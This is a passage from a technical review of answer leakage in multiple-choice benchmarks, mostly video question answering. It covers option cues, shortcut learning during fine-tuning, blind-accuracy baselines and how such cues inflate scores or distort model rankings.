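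More specific options are often longer, but specificity alone can give the key away. One question in the Ukrainian judges' exam that Ovcharov studied asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various". The two are about equally long, but only the first matches the wording of the civil code. Across the exam, picking the option with the most words scored only 30.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when given only the options.

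Ovcharov also tested whether the writers had copied the keys from statutes and invented the distractors. The opening words of the key appeared verbatim in Ukrainian legislation for 58.0% of questions, against 43.8% for distractors. Exactly one option had a match in 19.6% of questions, and that option was the key 65.1% of the time. He reports this as an accuracy of 12.8%, which is below chance, but that counts every other question as wrong. Guessing at random on those would bring the total to about 33%, so copying is a modest cue. Haiku was not clearly better on questions with copied keys, which suggests that it mostly relied on something else, such as how much an option sounded like real law.

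In TruthfulQA, negation gives away the true answer more than hedging does, although hedging is a familiar giveaway in exams, where options containing "never" or "always" are usually wrong. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the count of negations from their classifier, its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 62.5%. Removing only the hedging feature lowered it to 68.0%. The word "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones. According to the project's page at the University of Utah, 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. This is partly because TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, and the true answer to such a question is often a denial.

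The writing model's phrasing is harder to isolate. In MedHallu, word count alone gave an AUC of 0.710 and all six features together gave 0.821, so the false answers differed from the true ones in more than length. But six features cannot capture most habits of vocabulary. On SNLI, the set of sentence pairs in which crowd workers favoured words like "nobody", the same features gave an AUC of only 0.591, and Namjoo and colleagues note that a model trained on the full wording does better.

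The key can also stand out by how it relates to the other options. It tends to be the option most similar to the rest when the distractors are edited copies of it, as in the van example, and the odd one out when the distractors resemble one another more than they resemble the key. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, where a test-taker might pick the can just because it is the only drink container. A model can learn whichever rule works on its training data, but that rule may fail on another dataset.

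Namjoo and colleagues report that Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja exploited relations of this kind in the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA in 2025. Their small classifier looked for the odd one out and eliminated options that paraphrased each other, and it came close to the best models' scores without access to the questions. The TruthfulQA team then released a version with two options per question, where no option can be the odd one out. The new version still contained clues, as the six-feature classifier showed, and Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 83% on it without the questions.

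Some of this success may come from working out the question. The list with the soda can suggests a question about recycling, and a model that guesses this can answer properly, though it still relies on differences among the options. Balepur and colleagues asked three leading models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of questions with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% figure may be an underestimate, because a model can guess the question correctly and still have chosen its answer by a cue.

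Uneven answer frequencies can give the right answer away even when no option is worded unusually. If "U-turn" is the key in 8% of questions but fills only 2% of the distractor slots, it is four times as common among keys as among distractors, so it is a good guess whenever it appears. Uneven frequencies may also explain part of the 2.9 points above chance that remained in the rebuilt driving data. Each manoeuvre was the key in 6% to 8% of clips. If the distractors were drawn equally often from all the labels, always choosing the option that is most often the key would gain a point or two.

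The right answer can also appear more often in some positions than in others. *Guess Where* (Attali, 2001) found that people who write a single question prefer to put the right answer in a middle position rather than at either end, by as much as three or four to one.

### Why readers and length checks miss relational cues

A reviewer usually reads one question at a time and asks whether each distractor is wrong and believable. All three distractors in the van example pass that test. They would also have passed the driving study's checks for length and jargon, because they are as long as the key and use the same kind of words. UCNS says convergence is common but may be less obvious than other flaws.

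Automatic checks miss similarities between options when they score each option separately. The classifier that Namjoo and colleagues used would have an AUC of 0.5 on the van questions, because every description is equally common among keys and distractors. Counting repeated words across the list would catch this case, but options can also be similar in meaning. In an example from UCNS, three of the five options in a question about drug treatment belong to one class of drugs. A test-taker can rule out the other two even if the drug names have no words in common.

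A reviewer who knew which relation between the options to look for would not need many questions to detect it. If the option at the centre of the list were the right answer in ten four-option questions in a row, the odds of that happening by chance would be about one in a million. But options can be related in a great many ways, and a reviewer has to think of the right one before counting how often it occurs.

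## Why does fine-tuning find cues that the untrained model misses?

Fine-tuning gives the model feedback on every training question, so any feature that helps to pick out the key gains weight, even one that a human reviewer would not have thought to count. An off-the-shelf model has had no such feedback on the dataset. It may be able to tell which option shares the most words with the others, but it has not learned that this helps to identify the key.

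### How a cue weakens the training signal for the video

A model gives each option a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_i e^{s_i}$. The loss for one question is $-\log p_{\text{key}}$, and its slope tells how hard training pushes up the key's score:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{key}}} = 1 - p_{\text{key}}$$

When the model gives four options equal probability, the cross-entropy gradient on the correct answer's logit has a magnitude of 0.75, which falls to 0.05 once the model gives that answer a probability of 95%.

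Suppose the score combines two features, $s_j = a\,c_j + b\,v_j$. The cue $c_j$ is 1 for the key and 0 for every distractor. The visual feature $v_j$ also marks one option per question, but it marks the key in only 40% of questions because the model still reads the video badly. Both weights start at zero, so each of the four options has a probability of 0.25. The push on $a$ is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and the average push on $b$ is $0.40 - 0.25 = 0.15$, so the cue's weight at first grows five times as fast. If $b$ is still near zero when the cue alone gives the key a probability of 95%, the push on $b$ has fallen to 0.01. Learning to read the video better would raise the 40%, but the training signal for that shrinks in the same way.

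A less reliable cue leaves the model more to learn from the video. If a cue picks the correct answer in 92% of questions, and the model gives the cue's choice a 92% probability, the average push on the correct answer's score is 0.15, a fifth of its starting value of 0.75. If the cue is right in only half of the questions, and the model gives its choice a 50% probability, the average push is 0.67. This simple calculation leaves out a great deal, but it fits the two main experiments. In the driving study, the blind score reached about 92%, so the video could add little. In the study by Shin and colleagues, the blind score reached about 50%, and the model learned much more from the video.

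Once a model has learned a cue that is right on 92% of questions, about half of the remaining gradient comes from the 8% where the cue is wrong. Those exceptions could teach the model to use the video, but a large network can also memorise them.

### Older experiments with easy and hard features

Researchers developed most of this theory between 2018 and 2022, using networks much smaller than today's models. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for when frequent features use up the training signal and rarer ones stay unlearned. In its example, a photograph's brightness revealed whether it showed a cat or a dog. The network did not learn to use the animals' whiskers and outlines, which were still visible, because each appeared far less often than the brightness difference. An option cue that appears throughout a dataset has the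 same advantage over any one detail in the videos.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) showed that a small change in the data can cause this problem. A network had to separate two groups of points in a plane, which at first required both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, the horizontal coordinate was enough, and the network stopped using the vertical one. Longer training did not help, and neither did Adam, a training algorithm that rescales small gradients. The paper also proves that strengthening the stronger of two linked features can reduce a trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes and two features, in a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly.

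*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. In one test, each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% using only the digit. Replacing the vehicle at random made no difference, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicles alone.

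In another test, Shah and colleagues gave networks a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones that each allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature even though it was less accurate, and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kind of network learned the complex ones and scored 100%. This closely resembles the driving study, in which replacing the distractors made a model depend on the video.

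The networks with the simple feature scored 98% to almost 100% on their training data. They had therefore fitted nearly all the exceptions to that feature without learning the better features, presumably by memorising the exceptions. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly concludes from more recent theory that success on the training data, learning of the real signal and fitting of noise need not increase together.

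*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If the loss is much steeper in the directions that encode syntax than in those that encode meaning, the model learns mostly syntax at first. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about steepness, which the paper supports with measurements. The result makes it plausible that a model would learn a generator's phrasing before harder features.

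### Text often has a head start

Competition can also arise between whole types of input, such as images and text. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, studied a system that has one small network per input type and adds the networks' outputs. They proved that joint training can leave some input types poorly learned, even though each could be learned well alone. In their proof, the input type that happens to best fit its network's random starting weights wins.

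The language part of a current video model has usually trained on huge amounts of text before it receives any images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) varied the length of this text-only stage. The longer it lasted, the less active the visual parts of the network became, and the less the model attended to images. The usual fine-tuning method may add to this imbalance. Kulgod and colleagues (in their main experiment) and Shin and colleagues updated only the language part of their models, so training could change how a model used visual information but not how it extracted that information from the frames.

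However, fine-tuning does not always teach a model to use a perfect cue. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The researchers added a cue to every training frame, and this cue was enough to identify the task. The model had not learned the cue after 15,005 training steps, because it could already follow the instructions and they fitted the data well. The paper concludes that when either of two cues would be enough, a model relies on the one it was better at using before training.

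This suggests that a model already good at a visual task should learn less from the options. The available experiments don't test this well, because none of the seven models that Shin and colleagues fine-tuned was already very good at the task. Before fine-tuning, they scored between 25.8% and 53.5% with the video, on questions where chance was about 26%.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, tracked the balance between text and images during training. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an image model with seven billion parameters, on a standard set of instructions and answers. They then compared two gains in the log-probability of the correct answer $y$, given the instruction $x$ and the image $v$:

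$$R = \log P_{\text{now}}(y \mid x, v) - \log P_{\text{start}}(y \mid x, v), \qquad B = \log P_{\text{now}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $P_{\text{start}}$ is the probability the model gave before this training, and $P_{\text{now}}$ is the probability it gives later in training. The gain without the image, $B$, was nearly the same as the gain with it, $R$, throughout training. Chen and Li take this as strong evidence that the improvement came from the text.

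That reading is probably too strong. The answers were often whole sentences, and most words in a sentence are easy to predict from the words before them. A model that learned only the usual style and length of the answers would improve by the same amount with or without the image. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that such common, easy words make up much of the training signal in language models generally. Multiple-choice training avoids this problem when the model produces only a letter.

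### The precedent: SWAG and BERT

*SWAG*, a 2018 benchmark with machine-written wrong answers, seemed free of easy cues until a stronger model trained on it. It gave models the start of a video caption and four possible endings. The right ending usually came from the real caption, and a small language model wrote the others. To avoid the cues found in earlier datasets, the researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings per caption. They repeatedly found the wrong endings that a group of simple classifiers could spot and replaced them with others from this pool, until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to little better than random guessing.

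The best model at the time scored 59.2% after training on the finished questions, and people scored 88%. A model that saw only the endings still scored about 43%, and the paper warned that subtle cues probably remained.

Google's language model BERT appeared soon afterwards and scored 86.7% after fine-tuning. Zellers and colleagues then trained and tested BERT on altered versions of the questions. Without the start of the caption, it scored 74.8%. When they kept the start but shuffled the words within each ending, its score fell by less than ten points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model's score on the intact questions.

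Zellers and colleagues trained BERT afresh on each version, so the 74.8% measures how much a model can learn from the endings alone. It does not prove that BERT ignored the captions when it had them. Testing the SWAG-trained BERT on different data gives better evidence. It scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, the replacement that the researchers built with a better text generator, and 28% on the HellaSwag questions taken from how-to articles, a kind of text that SWAG lacked. HellaSwag was also harder than SWAG, since BERT reached only 47.3% when trained on it, but a model with a general grasp of everyday events should have done better than 28%.

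After training on 64 examples, BERT outscored an earlier model trained on the full set of 73,000, though it needed more than 16,000 to come close to human accuracy. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on the small language model's endings never fell below about 75%, so those endings contained a cue that the simple classifiers had missed. When the more capable GPT wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

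### The same effect in current video models

Shin and colleagues found the same pattern in video models in a November 2026 study. They drew their questions from Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. Each clip is labeled with a template from a fixed list, such as "Moving [X] up" or "Opening [X]". The researchers grouped 47 of the templates into 16 families whose members differ only in what happens over time. The correct answer is the clip's own template with the object's name filled in, and the wrong answers are mostly other templates from the same family.

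The researchers showed each question to the off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-VL-7B three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and dropped the questions it always got right. This removed about 10% of the questions and left 56,922 for training and 8,016 for testing. All seven models used the same filtered set.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's blind score from 19.3% to 49.8%. The score was already far above chance after the first pass through the data, so the rise was not the result of training for too long. It was also well above chance with only 1,000 training questions, and it grew as the researchers added more. The seven video models that showed the effect were built on five language model families, so the effect was not specific to one language model.

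When Shin and colleagues reordered the options on every pass through the data, the blind score still rose by 30.2 points, compared with 30.5 in the original run, so position was not the cue.

They also read off the answer that Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have given at different depths of the network. Without the video, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was at chance halfway through, 40% at three quarters of the depth and 50% at the end. With the video, it was at chance halfway through, then 52% and 89%. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that image models rely on language patterns first and use visual evidence only in later layers. In the fine-tuned video model, though, answers from the cue and answers from the video both formed late, so the model did not rely on the cue simply because the cue settled the answer before the video information arrived.

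### Could the filter explain the rise?

The filter removes questions that a model answers correctly, so the model's guesses tend to be wrong on the questions that remain. That is why Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 19.3%, below the 25.7% expected from random guessing (chance is slightly above 25% because one question family has three options). A fine-tuned model could exploit this by learning to avoid the option it preferred before fine-tuning.

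This cannot be the full explanation. The old favourite is wrong in 80.7% of the questions. A model that always avoided it and guessed among the other three options would be right in a third of those, or about 27% of all questions, far below 49.8%.

Another cue comes from how the researchers built the questions. Eight of the families have only two templates, so the researchers added two from outside the family to make four options. The added options are never correct. A model that learned to ignore them would have a 50% chance on each of the 3,433 test questions in those families. If it guessed randomly on the rest, it would score about 36% overall.

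| Strategy without the video | Something-Something v2 | Perception Test |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 25.7% | 33.3% |
| Avoid the original model's choice | about 27% | about 39% |
| Ignore the extra options | about 36% | does not apply |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.8% | 38.3% |

The remaining 14 points could come from several sources. Combining the two strategies would score more than either alone. Some templates are also more common than others in the same family. Real knowledge about objects may help too, since one family asks whether something fell "like a rock" or "like a feather or paper", and the options name the object. Blind scores for each family would help separate these explanations.

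Shin and colleagues stress that such regularities are hard to identify in advance, and the extra options are a good example. They are easy to overlook when reading one question at a time. The filter could not remove them as a cue because a model that had not trained on the data could not detect that they were never right. Reif and Schwartz (2023) had similarly argued in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that subtle cues in text datasets survive filtering and become harder to track.

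### What happens on a different benchmark

On Perception Test, fine-tuning left the model's accuracy with the video at 61.1% but raised its accuracy without the video from 21.3% to 38.3%. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model applied its learned shortcut to these new questions, partly in place of the video.

Unlike the gain on Something-Something v2, the 17-point rise on Perception Test could be explained by the model moving away from its old choices. Perception Test has three options per question, so chance is 33.3%, and the researchers had filtered these questions in the same way. A model that lost its old preferences and guessed at random would gain 12 points. One that avoided the original model's choices would score about 39%, slightly more than the fine-tuned model did.

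The model's confidence is better evidence that something carried over. Shin and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over the options, with 100% meaning a perfectly even spread. On Perception Test without the video, uncertainty fell from about 82% before fine-tuning to 33% after it. The model had become much more confident in answers based on the text alone, although its accuracy was only five points above chance.

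Relying on this shortcut probably also made the model somewhat less accurate when it had the video. A version trained on the same data with the researchers' method, which suppresses most of the shortcut, scored 64.3% on Perception Test.

Fine-tuning still taught the model something useful about video. The researchers tried five more benchmarks, filtered in the same way, and accuracy with the video rose on four of them:

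| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinoground | 55.9% | 63.5% | +13.5 points |
| AoTBench | 41.3% | 53.1% | +10.9 points |
| MVBench | 58.0% | 56.5% | +7.8 points |
| TVBench | 42.4% | 44.3% | +7.6 points |
| TempCompass | 64.0% | 65.8% | +4.0 points |

Accuracy with the video rose most on Vinoground and AoTBench, which focus on the order of events and the direction of time. The training questions asked about similar things, such as whether a person was opening or closing something. Accuracy without the video also rose most on these two benchmarks, so the same training run can give a model both a transferable skill and a stronger tendency to answer without the video.

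## How much of a benchmark score can come from learned cues?

VSI-Bench consists of questions about videos of real rooms, covering distances, sizes, directions and the order in which objects appear. Brown and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning can raise a score on this benchmark with and without the video.

The researchers made their training questions as similar to the test as they could. They filled in the benchmark's question templates with object counts, object positions and room sizes from the training portions of the three collections of scanned rooms behind VSI-Bench. This gave them seven of the eight question types, all except route planning. They drew 10,000 questions at random, with at most 20 of each type per scene, and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them.

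| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Blind | Blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 points |
| Fine-tuned | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| Change | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

Always giving the most frequent answer to each question type would score 34.0%. Brown and colleagues describe the off-the-shelf model's blind score as above chance, but it is eight points below this baseline. Learning only the most frequent answers would therefore account for 8.1 points of the 18.8-point gain in blind score.

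The other 10.7 points probably came from finer patterns. For example, the dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm. In questions about the order of appearance, "clock" came fourth in all 50 correct answers that included it. A model can use the clock pattern to choose between the listed orders, so it is an option cue. Questions about size are one of four types, out of eight, that ask for a number and have no options, so the dishwasher pattern is not an option cue. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning can raise blind accuracy, but weak evidence about the wording of options.

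### Why the blind gap is hard to interpret

The two averages do not show which questions the model got right each time, so they do not establish that only 1.6 of the 20.4 points came from learning to use the video.

Let $s$ be the share of questions the model gets right both with and without the video, $v$ the share it gets right only with the video, and $t$ the share it gets right only without it. Full accuracy is $F = s + v$ and blind accuracy is $B = s + t$, so

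$$F - B = v - t$$

Suppose that full accuracy is 57% and blind accuracy is 45%. The overlap $s$ cannot be more than 45%, so $v$ is at least 57 − 45 = 12%. The overlap also cannot be less than 2%, because otherwise the two sets of correct answers would cover more than 100% of the questions. So $v$ is at most 57 − 2 = 55%. The video could be essential for an eighth of the questions or for more than half of them, and the blind gap would be 12 points either way. (On VSI-Bench this is only approximate, because numerical answers earn partial credit for being close.)

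The top of that range is implausible, since the model would have to get 43% of the questions right only when it could not see the video. To find the real figure, researchers have to compare the two answers to each question. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, did this for 600 questions from the benchmark Video-MME, using a black screen for the blind test:

| | Right with black screen | Wrong with black screen |
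|---|---|---|
| Right with video | 30% | 31% |
| Wrong with video | 6–7% | 32% |

From the totals alone, the share of questions the model answered correctly only with the video could have been between about 24% and 61%. The actual share was 31%.

Lee describes the 6–7% as questions where the video hurts, but luck could explain them. With the video, 39% of the answers were wrong. Random guessing among four options on the black screen would get a quarter of those questions right, or almost 10% of the whole test.

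To measure what fine-tuning added, researchers would need to test the model on each question with and without the video, both before and after training. They could then check whether the questions the model began answering correctly with the video were the same ones it began answering correctly without the video.

### Allowing for a higher blind score

The blind gap also has less room to grow as blind accuracy rises. On VSI-Bench, it could have been as large as 74.1 points before fine-tuning but only 55.3 points after it. Dividing the gap by this maximum gives a rescaled score:

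$$R = \frac{F - B}{100 - B}$$

$R$ rose from 14.6% (10.8/74.1) before fine-tuning to 22.4% (12.4/55.3) afterwards. Since $v$ is never smaller than $F - B$, $R$ is the minimum share of the questions missed without the video that the model gets right with it. The increase suggests that the model learned to use the videos better, although the blind gap hardly changed.

By the same calculation, the rescaled score of Shin and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 36.9% to 79.3%, so it learned far more from its videos than LLaVA-Video-7B did in the VSI-Bench experiment.

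Rescaling works badly when blind accuracy is very high. In the driving study by Kulgod and colleagues, a blind score of 91.9% left only about eight points to divide by, so a few wrongly labelled questions could change the result a lot. The remaining questions may also be unusually hard, in which case a low rescaled score is a poor measure of the model's visual ability.

### How much can models answer before fine-tuning?

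Blind accuracy comes partly from a model's existing knowledge and partly from training on similar questions. Tests of off-the-shelf models show roughly how much comes from existing knowledge. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reported results for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks. The last column below applies the rescaling to the paper's figures.

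| Benchmark | Chance | Best simple rule | Blind | With video | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 63% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 78% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 73% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 57% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 50% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 72% |

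The model kept about half of its accuracy without the video, but random guessing accounts for much of that. It kept an average of 29% of its accuracy above chance, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema.

Easily measured cues in the options explain only part of the model's blind score. The "best simple rule" is the most successful of five, such as choosing the longest option or the one most similar to the others. Piercy and colleagues picked the best rule for each benchmark after scoring all five, which gave the rules an advantage, yet the model's blind score was higher by 10.8 points on average. The rest could come from world knowledge, subtler cues or questions the model had seen in training, and these results don't distinguish between them. When the researchers hid the question and the options but left the video, accuracy was close to chance, so a habit of choosing certain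 letters is not the explanation.

A blind score can also look too low because of how a program marks the answers. On one blind run of QBench-Video, the benchmark's own marking program gave the model 17.3%, far below chance, because it rejected 562 of the 868 answers for having the letter in parentheses. A more tolerant program gave the same answers 50.8%.

Errors in the answer key also affect the rescaled score, because dividing by 100 − B assumes that a perfect viewer would score 100%. When Piercy and colleagues had people recheck LVBench, the right answer to 94 of the 1,530 answerable questions was another of the original options, not the one in the key. A perfect viewer would lose about six points under the published key.

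Stronger models tend to answer more video questions correctly without seeing the video. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only the questions and options from three video benchmarks. On Video-MME, where chance is 25%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.3% and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%. On VideoMMMU, a set of expert-level questions where chance is 9.8%, the scores were 52.7% and 61.1%.

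Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40–60% of the questions in such benchmarks, but this includes lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it will score $k + (1-k)/4$ on average. A score of 58.2% therefore corresponds to a $k$ of about 44%.

The same benchmark can therefore look sound or weak depending on the model used to test it. On EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, Lee found black-screen scores of 20.6% to 31.8% for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, while Piercy and colleagues found 48.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

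However, testing LLaVA-Video-7B before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem on VSI-Bench, because its blind score was higher than the score from always giving the same answer only after fine-tuning.

### When do learned cues change a ranking?

If every model gained the same number of points from cues, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be right. Fine-tuning can also distort the ranking, because only some of the models have trained on questions like those in the test.

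After training on the 10,000 template questions, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 44.7% on VSI-Bench without the video. *SIMS-V* (Brown, Ray and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for three models that were given the video. LLaVA-Video-7B scored well above GPT-4o (34.0%), about level with Gemini 1.5 Pro (45.4%) and below Gemini 2.5 Pro (51.5%).

With the video, the small fine-tuned model scored 57.1%, more than five points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a debiased version of VSI-Bench, which leaves out many of the questions that are easiest to answer without the video, it scored 48.7%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.1%.

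Rankings of off-the-shelf models can change as well. InternVL2.5-8B was 1.1 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original VSI-Bench but 4.7 points behind it on the debiased version. In Lee's tests on Video-MME, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-2B scored 51.4% and 51.3% with the video. With a black screen instead, they scored 40.7% and 29.5%, so the smaller model's accuracy fell about twice as much.

Such cases seem to be exceptions. Across the 20 models in Lee's paper, the correlation between accuracy and the blind gap is about 0.9, although Lee describes it as weak. It is still about 0.85 without the two largest InternVL models, which ran in a compressed form and gained nothing from the video. Some correlation is inevitable because accuracy is one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap, but models with higher accuracy still usually gained more from the video.

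### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Researchers still train models on questions that imitate a particular benchmark. *Exemplar2VQA* (2026), for instance, generated about 10,000 questions for VSI-Bench and fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on them. A higher score on the imitated benchmark is weak evidence of a new skill, because Brown and colleagues raised blind accuracy by 18.8 points with the same number of questions.

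A debiased test is more informative, but only if it is used to measure the gain from training. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports two trained models that scored 62.7% and 63.3% on VSI-Bench and 6.3 points lower on the debiased version. The researchers take the modest drop as evidence of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B scored 5.4 points lower on the debiased version before any fine-tuning and 8.4 points lower after it, so a drop of about six points doesn't show whether a model learned cues in training. The growth of the drop during training is more relevant. For LLaVA-Video-7B the drop grew by three points, so the model gained 17.4 points on the debiased version, compared with 20.4 on the original.

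Training that improves a model's score on one benchmark can also lower its scores on others. In *Beyond 3D VQAs*, Yeh, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared models specialised in spatial questions with the general models they came from. SpaceR-7B and ViLaSR-7B improved by 14.2% and 12.7% on VSI-Bench, probably because their training data closely resembled it. On three other spatial benchmarks, the specialised models got worse, by as much as 7.7%.

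Yeh and colleagues conclude that these models had memorised patterns specific to their training data. That is plausible, but training on a narrow task can also make a model lose general abilities, even if the data contain no cues. Blind scores before and after training would help separate the two explanations. The researchers were also arguing for their own training method, which does not use questions about 3D scenes.

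They tested the value of dataset statistics more directly. They averaged the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's answers and put these averages in the prompt of an off-the-shelf model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, along with the video. Its score for estimating distances between objects rose from 0.14 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. VLM-3R, a model fine-tuned for spatial questions, scored 0.49.

This shows how much a model can gain without learning to see better, but the model's low starting score makes the effect look larger than it is. Always giving the most frequent distance would score 0.32, more than twice the model's initial score. Some of the gain may have come from learning what a reasonable answer looks like. The averages helped much less with room size, raising the score from 0.24 to 0.38, while VLM-3R scored 0.67. Fine-tuning apparently taught VLM-3R something about room size that the averages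 did not provide.

Training on poorly chosen questions can lower accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues studied Video-R1-260K, a training set in which GPT-5-mini could answer 31% of the questions without the video or image. Before training on this set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 54.6% on three video benchmarks with 16 frames per video. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, lowered that average to 52.0% when it used the full set, but raised it to 56.8% when it used only the questions that GPT-5-mini had missed.

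Fine-tuning can also raise blind accuracy on an outside test without improving accuracy with the video, as Shin and colleagues found on Perception Test.

### Simulated rooms and real videos

Other models have learned skills from synthetic data that carried over to real images and videos. Brown, Ray and colleagues used a 3D simulator to create videos of artificial homes, then had a program write questions from the simulator's records. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 25,000 of these questions and tested it on real videos:

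| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 36.0% | 44.4% | +8.4 |
| VSI-Bench, debiased | 30.7% | 38.4% | +7.7 |
| OpenEQA | 34.6% | 43.2% | +8.6 |
| MME-RealWorld (lite) | 35.2% | 39.7% | +4.5 |

Almost all of the gain remained on the debiased test. The training questions imitated a different benchmark from OpenEQA, which covers indoor environments, so the improvement on OpenEQA is better evidence of a general skill. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, gained 5.4 points on both versions of VSI-Bench but only 0.1 on OpenEQA.

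The results for individual question types are also uneven. LLaVA-Video-7B's score for distances rose from 15.2% to 35.2%, but always giving the most frequent answer would score 32.0%, so much of the gain could come from learning a sensible range of distances. The gain on order of appearance is more convincing. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 58.3%, compared with 25.2% for always giving the most frequent answer, and the rise was just as large on the debiased version. The simulated homes are also unlikely to share the benchmark's quirks, such as the clock that always appears fourth.

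The 10,000 questions about real rooms raised the same model's VSI-Bench score by 20.4 points, more than twice as much as the 25,000 questions about simulated rooms. Part of the difference may come from object sizes and answer frequencies that were similar in the real-room training data and the test. But training on real footage also prepares a model better for a test on real footage, so the difference does not measure how much of the gain came from cues.

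### Coloured shapes and real photographs

In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) designed training data with almost no cues in the answer options. Each image showed one coloured shape on a black background, and the question asked which of nine regions contained it. The options were always the same nine regions in random order, and each region was correct equally often, so a model that could not see the images could score no more than 11.1% on average.

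They fine-tuned five models on 1,296 of these images and then asked them the same kind of question about objects in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Synthetic test, after | Gain | Real photographs, after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 100% | +58 | 43% | +13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 100% | +33 | 65% | +20 |
| Molmo | 96% | +34 | 58% | +21 |
| Qwen2-VL | 99% | +38 | 60% | +21 |
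| CLIP | 100% | +88 | 22% | 0 |

Four of the models improved by 13 to 21 points on real photographs, and most of that improvement came from the first 130 training images. Option cues cannot explain this, because the training data contained none. The four models had previously confused particular regions, often mistaking the middle of the image for the top, and training corrected many of these errors.

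Scores on the synthetic test still greatly overstated what the models could do. Even with option cues removed, its simple images were easier than cluttered photographs. All five models scored at least 96% on the synthetic test, but none scored more than 65% on the photographs. The photograph score of CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, did not improve.

Synthetic images also had no clear advantage over equally well-balanced real ones. The same four models averaged 59% on the photographs after training on 1,296 COCO questions with balanced objects and positions, compared with 57% after synthetic training. Rizzoli and colleagues emphasise that their synthetically trained models did better than models trained on all 161,086 COCO questions, but training on the full set had failed badly, and LLaVA-NeXT produced only empty answers afterwards.

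The experiment covers one simple task and models with at most eight billion parameters. A program also had the exact position of each shape, so it could list every possible answer without using a language model to write distractors. Listing every answer is much harder for questions about why someone did something or what happened next.

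## Which tests show that a dataset gives its answers away?

The blind ceiling is the best score any strategy can reach without seeing the input, and it measures how far a dataset gives its answers away. Nobody can calculate it for real questions, because nobody knows how likely each option is to be correct. An auditor can only try strategies, and the best score found is a lower bound on the ceiling. A high blind score therefore shows that the questions give answers away, whichever model produced it, but a low score may only mean that the auditor tried a poor strategy.

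### Simple rules

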